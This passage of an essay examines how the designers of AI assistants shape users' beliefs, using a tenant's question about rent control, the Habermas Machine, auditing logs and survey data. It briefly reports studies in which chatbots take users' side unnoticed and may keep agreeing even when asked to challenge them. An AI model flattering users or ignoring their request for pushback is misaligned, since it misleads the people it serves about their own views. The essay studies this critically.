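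Members of a small group first write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise it, and the system revises it. In experiments with several thousand people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

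Unlike the others, this design includes people who hold the opposing view. The tenant's landlord can object to her argument himself, so she doesn't depend on a model's prediction of what he would say. In later work on maximum equal approval, Stray and colleagues also look for wording that both sides accept, but for a single answer that anyone might read. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot left people more willing to talk to a human opponent, so a conversation with an AI system might prepare someone for mediation.

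The designer still chooses who joins the group, what question they discuss and which voting rule picks the winner. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so it can favour a mistake that everyone shares, as maximum equal approval can.

### One question through two designs

The tenant asks, "Why does rent control keep neighbourhoods together?"

An assistant that broadens questions has to choose which broader question to ask. "Does rent control keep neighbourhoods together?" removes her assumption but keeps her subject. "What are the effects of rent control?" adds construction, which favours the landlords' case if the studies find that less gets built. "How can a city help people stay in their homes?" adds housing subsidies and makes rent control one option among several. All three are reasonable, and a designer who wanted a particular answer could steer towards it by choosing among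 them, even if the rest of the dialogue were neutral. The designer also decides whether the assistant tells her that the question has changed.

An assistant designed to ask before it argues would first ask a user who supports rent control why she thinks it works. Suppose she replies that her neighbours have stayed for years. The assistant could point out that she sees the people who stayed but not those who never managed to move in. Or it could ask whether her neighbours would have left without rent control, which tests her evidence without mentioning newcomers. The designer's instructions influence which objection she hears and determine whether the assistant stops after one exchange or continues until she gives way.

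The designer's choice of whom to challenge would be the hardest for a user to see. Suppose half of a city's residents are 80 percent sure that rent control does more good than harm, the other half are only 20 percent sure, and a good challenge moves anyone 10 points toward the middle, which is roughly the size of the effect in *Just the Facts*. If the assistant challenges everyone, the two groups end up at 70 and 30 percent, and the city's average stays at 50. If it challenges only the supporters, they end up at 70 and 20, and the average falls to 45. Even if each conversation were accurate, polite and useful to the person in it, the designer would still have shifted the city's opinion.

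### Whose idea of good reasoning?

Critics can object that all these designs replace the designer's conclusions with the designer's standards. An assistant that tests the tenant's view needs some standard for what counts as a good reason and which opposing views are worth considering. If it asks for published studies whenever she makes a claim, it discounts what she has seen on her own street. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI classifier determined which beliefs counted as conspiracy theories, although Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some conspiracies are real.

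The objection is correct that no method is neutral, but whether a method steers the user depends on the designer's aims. Two designers who both want the tenant to believe what the evidence supports might still disagree about whether to ask her questions first. She could end up with different views depending on whose assistant she talked to, even though neither designer used her for some other purpose. But she can't tell whether a designer chose a method honestly or out of self-interest, so she needs some protection against self-interested choices.

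One reply is that outsiders can inspect a method more easily than a conclusion. An auditor doesn't have to know whether rent control works to check whether an assistant challenges tenants and landlords equally hard. *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines* proposes that systems keep logs of their search queries, how they ranked the results, which options they showed and when they intervened. With these logs, an auditor could see whether the assistant broadened landlords' questions differently from tenants'.

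This is a good reply, but equal rules can have unequal effects. Suppose an assistant accepts only published studies as evidence, whoever is speaking. If researchers have written a great deal about construction and little about what families lose when they have to move, the rule favours landlords but would still pass the auditor's test. An inspection also can't make a company offer an assistant that challenges users. Users tend to prefer agreement, so a company that picks whichever version they rate higher may drop the challenge. Broadening is the most likely to survive that choice, since Leung and Urminsky's participants found broad answers as useful as narrow ones.

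Another reply is to let users set the degree of challenge, from "just answer" to "argue with me". This respects the tenant's wishes, and users can't fairly object to an argument they asked for. A survey seems to suggest that many people would ask for one. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that 77 percent of respondents wish AI "did a better job of providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information".

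The figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, which describes surveys of more than 2,000 people around the world. The original finding is narrower, since 77.4 percent agreed that AI systems should provide alternative viewpoints or corrective information "when users discuss inaccurate topics". Someone could agree with that while thinking of other people's mistakes, and still not want an assistant to question her own opinion of rent control. The wider version appears to come from the organisation itself, whose list of key findings leaves out the condition about inaccuracy.

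In the same research, 37 percent of users named "validation and understanding" as a primary benefit of AI. Both answers can be sincere, because people may want correction in principle but agreement during a conversation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* also reports that 44.5 percent of people feel more certain of their beliefs after using AI, while only 4.8 percent feel less certain. These figures are self-reported, so they don't establish how AI affected anyone's beliefs.

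A setting that makes a chatbot challenge its user would mainly help people who already suspect they need it. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment barely noticed when a chatbot took their side, and someone who thinks her assistant is fair has no reason to change the setting. Many users will probably keep the designer's default. The setting might also be unreliable. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, suggests without offering data that a chatbot may keep following a user's line of thought even when she asks it to challenge her.

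Having several independent systems limits any one designer's power only over people who use more than one. Consulting a second system takes effort, and people make little effort to check even when it's easy. When Sharma and colleagues' chatbots gave links to their sources, participants clicked on fewer than one link every two sessions. People who like agreement may also keep trying assistants until one agrees with them.

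A product could consult several systems automatically and show the tenant where they differ, so she wouldn't have to look for the disagreement herself. The product's designer would choose which systems to include and how to summarise their answers, but an auditor could check those choices against the original answers, and so could the tenant if the product let her read them.
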